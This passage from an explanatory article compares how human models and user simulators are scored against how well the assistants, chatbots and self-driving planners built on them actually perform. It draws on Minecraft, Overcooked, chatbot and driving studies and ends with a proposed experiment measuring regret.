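| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
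| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, with help | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with help | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000. Assigning equal probability to all of the game's roughly 20,000 actions would have scored better, at about 10.

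The researchers trained one assistant with each human model, then tested every assistant with all eight models. The PPO and AlphaZero models had very poor scores, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants seemed to come from the piKL models, even though the imitation model trained on all the recordings had the best cross-entropy. Simulated builders working with the piKL-trained assistants finished more of the house and needed to take fewer actions themselves. The imitation model's lead in cross-entropy was small for people building alone (1.89 against 1.98) and larger for people with help (1.99 against 2.20). Both comparisons come from only five people.

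When Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the piKL model, they also rejected a setting with a better score. That setting kept the model's search closer to imitation and lowered the cross-entropy from 1.98 to 1.91, but the model had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 75% under the setting they chose and 80% for real people. So they were already judging the model partly by its behavior over a whole session.

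### How small errors add up

A simulated building session, like the simulated walks past 50 pillars, continues from the model's own earlier moves, so small errors can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this accumulation is why the imitation models build slowly.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in familiar situations, and a session lasts 1,500 steps. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it makes 1.5 mistakes per session on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, every later step is also wrong, and the expected number of wrong steps is about 720. For a mistake rate ε and a session of *T* steps, the two averages are

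$$\varepsilon T\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

While ε*T* is well below 1, the second is roughly ε*T*²/2, so doubling the session length roughly quadruples the damage. Both versions of the model would get the same score on recorded moves.

The piKL models can recover because their search looks for moves that earn points from whatever state they reach. This may explain why they build at nearly human speed. An assistant that trains with a slow, error-prone partner may also learn to expect mistakes that real people rarely make.

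Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, measured compounding errors in a model that predicts a car's path and then drives the car along it. At a busy intersection in Frankfurt, the simulated car collided in 1.43% of six-second drives when it followed one prediction to the end, and in 14.04% when it made a new prediction every half second. Each new prediction took into account where everyone had moved, but it also started from wherever the car's earlier errors had taken it, and the model had learned only from human drivers' positions. When the researchers also trained the model on positions it had drifted to, the collision rate with half-second predictions fell to 5.81%. On another dataset, this extra training reduced collisions without changing the average distance from the human driver's path, so a point error would not have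 shown the improvement.

Compounding errors matter less for a robot that only forecasts other people and plans a second or two ahead. It sees where the person is before each new forecast, so the model's earlier mistakes don't carry over. These errors matter most when the assistant plans far ahead or, as in Minecraft, when the human model simulates the person for a whole training session.

### The trial with real players

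Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with the "both" version of piKL on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with another AI assistant and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other AI and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. So a human model based on recordings of five people was good enough to train an assistant that helped other people.

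The trial did not isolate the effect of the human model, because the two AI assistants also learned in different ways. The weaker one never planned around a human model. It first learned to predict the moves of the best-scoring imitation model, without seeing the plan of the house, and then learned to copy the expert.

The training method alone can greatly affect how much an assistant helps. In an earlier simulation, the researchers kept an imitation model as the partner and changed only the algorithm that trained the assistant. The assistant built at most about 7% of the house when trained with versions of PPO and 27% when trained with AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm. To test whether piKL's advantage holds with real people, they would need to have people build with several assistants, all trained by AssistanceZero but with different human models.

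### From Overcooked to chatbots

Training an assistant with an imitation of people became prominent through Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Suh and colleagues describe how Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a model that imitated human players and found that it could coordinate with real ones. Agents that train only with other artificial agents may settle on conventions that people don't understand. Like the PPO result in Minecraft, this is a reason to avoid training with partners that behave nothing like people, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two fairly good human models.

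Suh and colleagues ran a more controlled test with chatbots. They trained copies of a small chatbot with the same method and the same language models as judges, changing only the user simulator. One copy was trained with a language model prompted to role-play the user, and another with a fine-tuned version of that language model. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks such as blog posts. For at least five turns, each person compared replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

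People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original chatbot 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. Yet the judges gave the role-play-trained assistant an average grade of 88.5 out of 100 when the role-playing simulator acted as the user, up from 68.5 for the original chatbot. Its grade was only 72.9 when the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user.

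The study also offers some support for the log score. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned simulators of three sizes, and the larger ones tended to have lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log score. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real users' requests, with language models as judges. The three assistants beat the original chatbot 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, in order of simulator size. Simulators with better log scores tended to produce better assistants, but there were only three simulators, and no people compared these assistants. Using a larger or newer model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant gain.

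### Forecasts that steer a car

Driving researchers have made more comparisons, mostly in simulated traffic. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight prediction models to two planners and graded the driving on safety, speed and comfort. The models' average displacement error on a fixed set of recorded traffic had no significant correlation with driving performance. The more sophisticated planner even tended to drive better with models that had larger errors, though this trend was not significant.

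The researchers then measured the same error while each model was steering the car. Now larger errors clearly went with worse driving. They attribute most of the difference (77% with the simple planner and 70% with the other) to each model making the car drive differently, which changes how other road users behave.

This result is of limited use for choosing a model, because measuring the error this way requires running the car with the model, and a developer who does that can measure the driving directly. Some of the correlation may also come from bad driving increasing the error, since a car that drives badly could get into unusual situations that are hard to predict.

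The time needed to compute a forecast also affected how well the planner drove. When the simulated traffic moved in real time, the sophisticated planner drove best with a simple rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity. That rule takes about a millisecond to compute, while the two slowest models took more than 0.2 seconds and led to the worst driving. When the simulation allowed 30 times as long for planning, a rule that assumes constant acceleration did best, and a small neural network did better than the constant-velocity rule. None of the scores discussed so far penalizes late forecasts.

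*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for self-driving systems. Across seven systems, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving performance in a simulator, which is not significant (*p* = 0.43). The values in its table give −0.14 instead, which supports the same conclusion.

A score from the NAVSIM benchmark tracked driving performance much better than path error did. It simulates four seconds of the planned path and grades it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Over eight systems, its rank correlation with driving performance was 0.90. With so few systems, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the true correlation. Both measures grade the car's own planned path, not its forecasts of other people, so the study is only indirect evidence about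 human models.

The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress had a correlation of 0.83 with driving performance, but the part that measures collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance. Avoiding collisions is important, but any measure on which every system does almost equally well is of little help to a developer choosing between them.

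### Very few tests of whole forecasts

Most of the driving results concern point errors. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a probabilistic score. They combined several predictors with two planners. One planner considers only the most probable path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. The table shows some of the results, and higher driving scores are better.

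| Predictor | Final error, closest of six paths (m) | Driving score, single-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real future | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Autobot | 1.27 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR | 1.31 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.60 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger error, but it had the highest driving score of any real predictor with the contingency planner. With the single-path planner, the simple motion rules tied for the best score, but with the contingency planner they had the worst. Forecasting several paths is therefore of little use if the planner ignores all but one. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. Even when the single-path planner knew the real future, it scored slightly lower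 than the contingency planner did with the simple rules.

Bouzidi and colleagues also computed a log score, but only for the best-fitting predicted path rather than the whole forecast. With the single-path planner, the car tended to drive worse when the predictor had a worse score. The contingency planner was less sensitive to the score. The test had only 50 scenes, so the contingency planner's collision rates of 2% with MTR-Mini and 8% with MTR correspond to one scene and four scenes. The other road users also followed recorded paths and could not react to the car.

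*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides the strongest support for the log score. As the researchers trained larger models with more computing power, the log score on recorded traffic improved and fewer simulated drives failed. A drive counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. However, the two progress conditions reward imitation, as the log score does. All the models had the same basic design. After brief extra training, each model also proposed the car's own path, so the study didn't test forecasts with a separate planner.

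There is even less evidence on whether better calibration produces better assistants. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) measures the log score, a calibration error and driving performance, but it compares only two methods, too few to show a pattern. None of these studies relates an energy score to how well a car or an assistant performed.

Researchers who build models of physical systems have met the same problem. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the problem, which arises when developers train a model to predict well, then use it to earn a reward that was not part of its training. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that accurate predictions often don't lead to good actions. In one test from *How Latent Transition Geometry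 Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026), a change to a model increased its prediction error five steps ahead, but plans made with it succeeded more often. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the argument to human models used to train robots, because the usual measures test how closely a model resembles people, not how much a robot learns from it.

### An experiment that could settle it

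A decisive experiment would keep the planner fixed, change only the human model, and measure how well the robot does with real people. The quantity to measure is regret, the extra cost of planning with an imperfect model:

$$\text{Regret}(m)=C(\pi_m)-C(\pi^{*})$$

Here π_*m* is the robot's policy when it plans with model *m*, π* is its policy when it plans with the true probabilities, and *C* is the average cost with real people. *C*(π*) can't be measured because nobody knows the true probabilities. But it is the same for every model, so the researchers can rank the models by their measured costs alone.

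The corridor with two pillars would be a suitable task. A slow robot could take the left side, take the right side or wait, and people would choose their own route. The researchers would record one group of people walking through and use the recordings to build and score about 30 human models. A different group would then meet the robot without knowing which model it was using.

The models need different faults, because the experiment can't show which score is best if every score ranks them in the same order. The researchers could test models trained in different ways, along with deliberately damaged copies of a good model. One copy could have the right peaks with the wrong weights, another could blur both peaks into one, and a third could treat the choices at the two pillars as independent. Others could be too narrow or drift when they run on their own output.

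Before the second group arrives, the researchers would publish a list of the scores they plan to compare. It should include the log score, the Brier score, the energy score for whole paths, a calibration error, a best-of-K error and a score weighted towards the robot's decision. They would compute each score on the recorded walks, then again on the forecasts the robot makes during the trial. Comparing the two sets would show how much accuracy the models lose when people react to the robot.

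The main result for each score should be the regret of the model that ranks best on it. A correlation over all 30 models is less informative, because a few terrible models can produce a high correlation for almost any score. A model like the PPO builder would have this effect, although no developer who had seen its cross-entropy would choose it. The researchers could check whether a score succeeded by luck by repeating the selection on many random subsets of the models.

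The single-pillar example gives an idea of how many people the trial needs. Going right has an average cost of 4, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and waiting always has a cost of 3. The difference of 1 reaches twice its standard error after about 100 encounters, so 30 models would need about 3,000. Models that lead the robot to the same action in the same situation could share encounters, which would reduce the total. But a difference of 0.25 would take 16 times as many encounters to detect, so the experiment could identify scores that lead to high-cost choices more easily than it could rank the good scores.

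The researchers should then repeat the trial with a second planner, because the driving studies suggest that the best human model for one planner may not be the best for another. They could use Suh and colleagues' method to run a similar experiment with chatbots, with many more simulators, and with people's preferences in place of the robot's costs.
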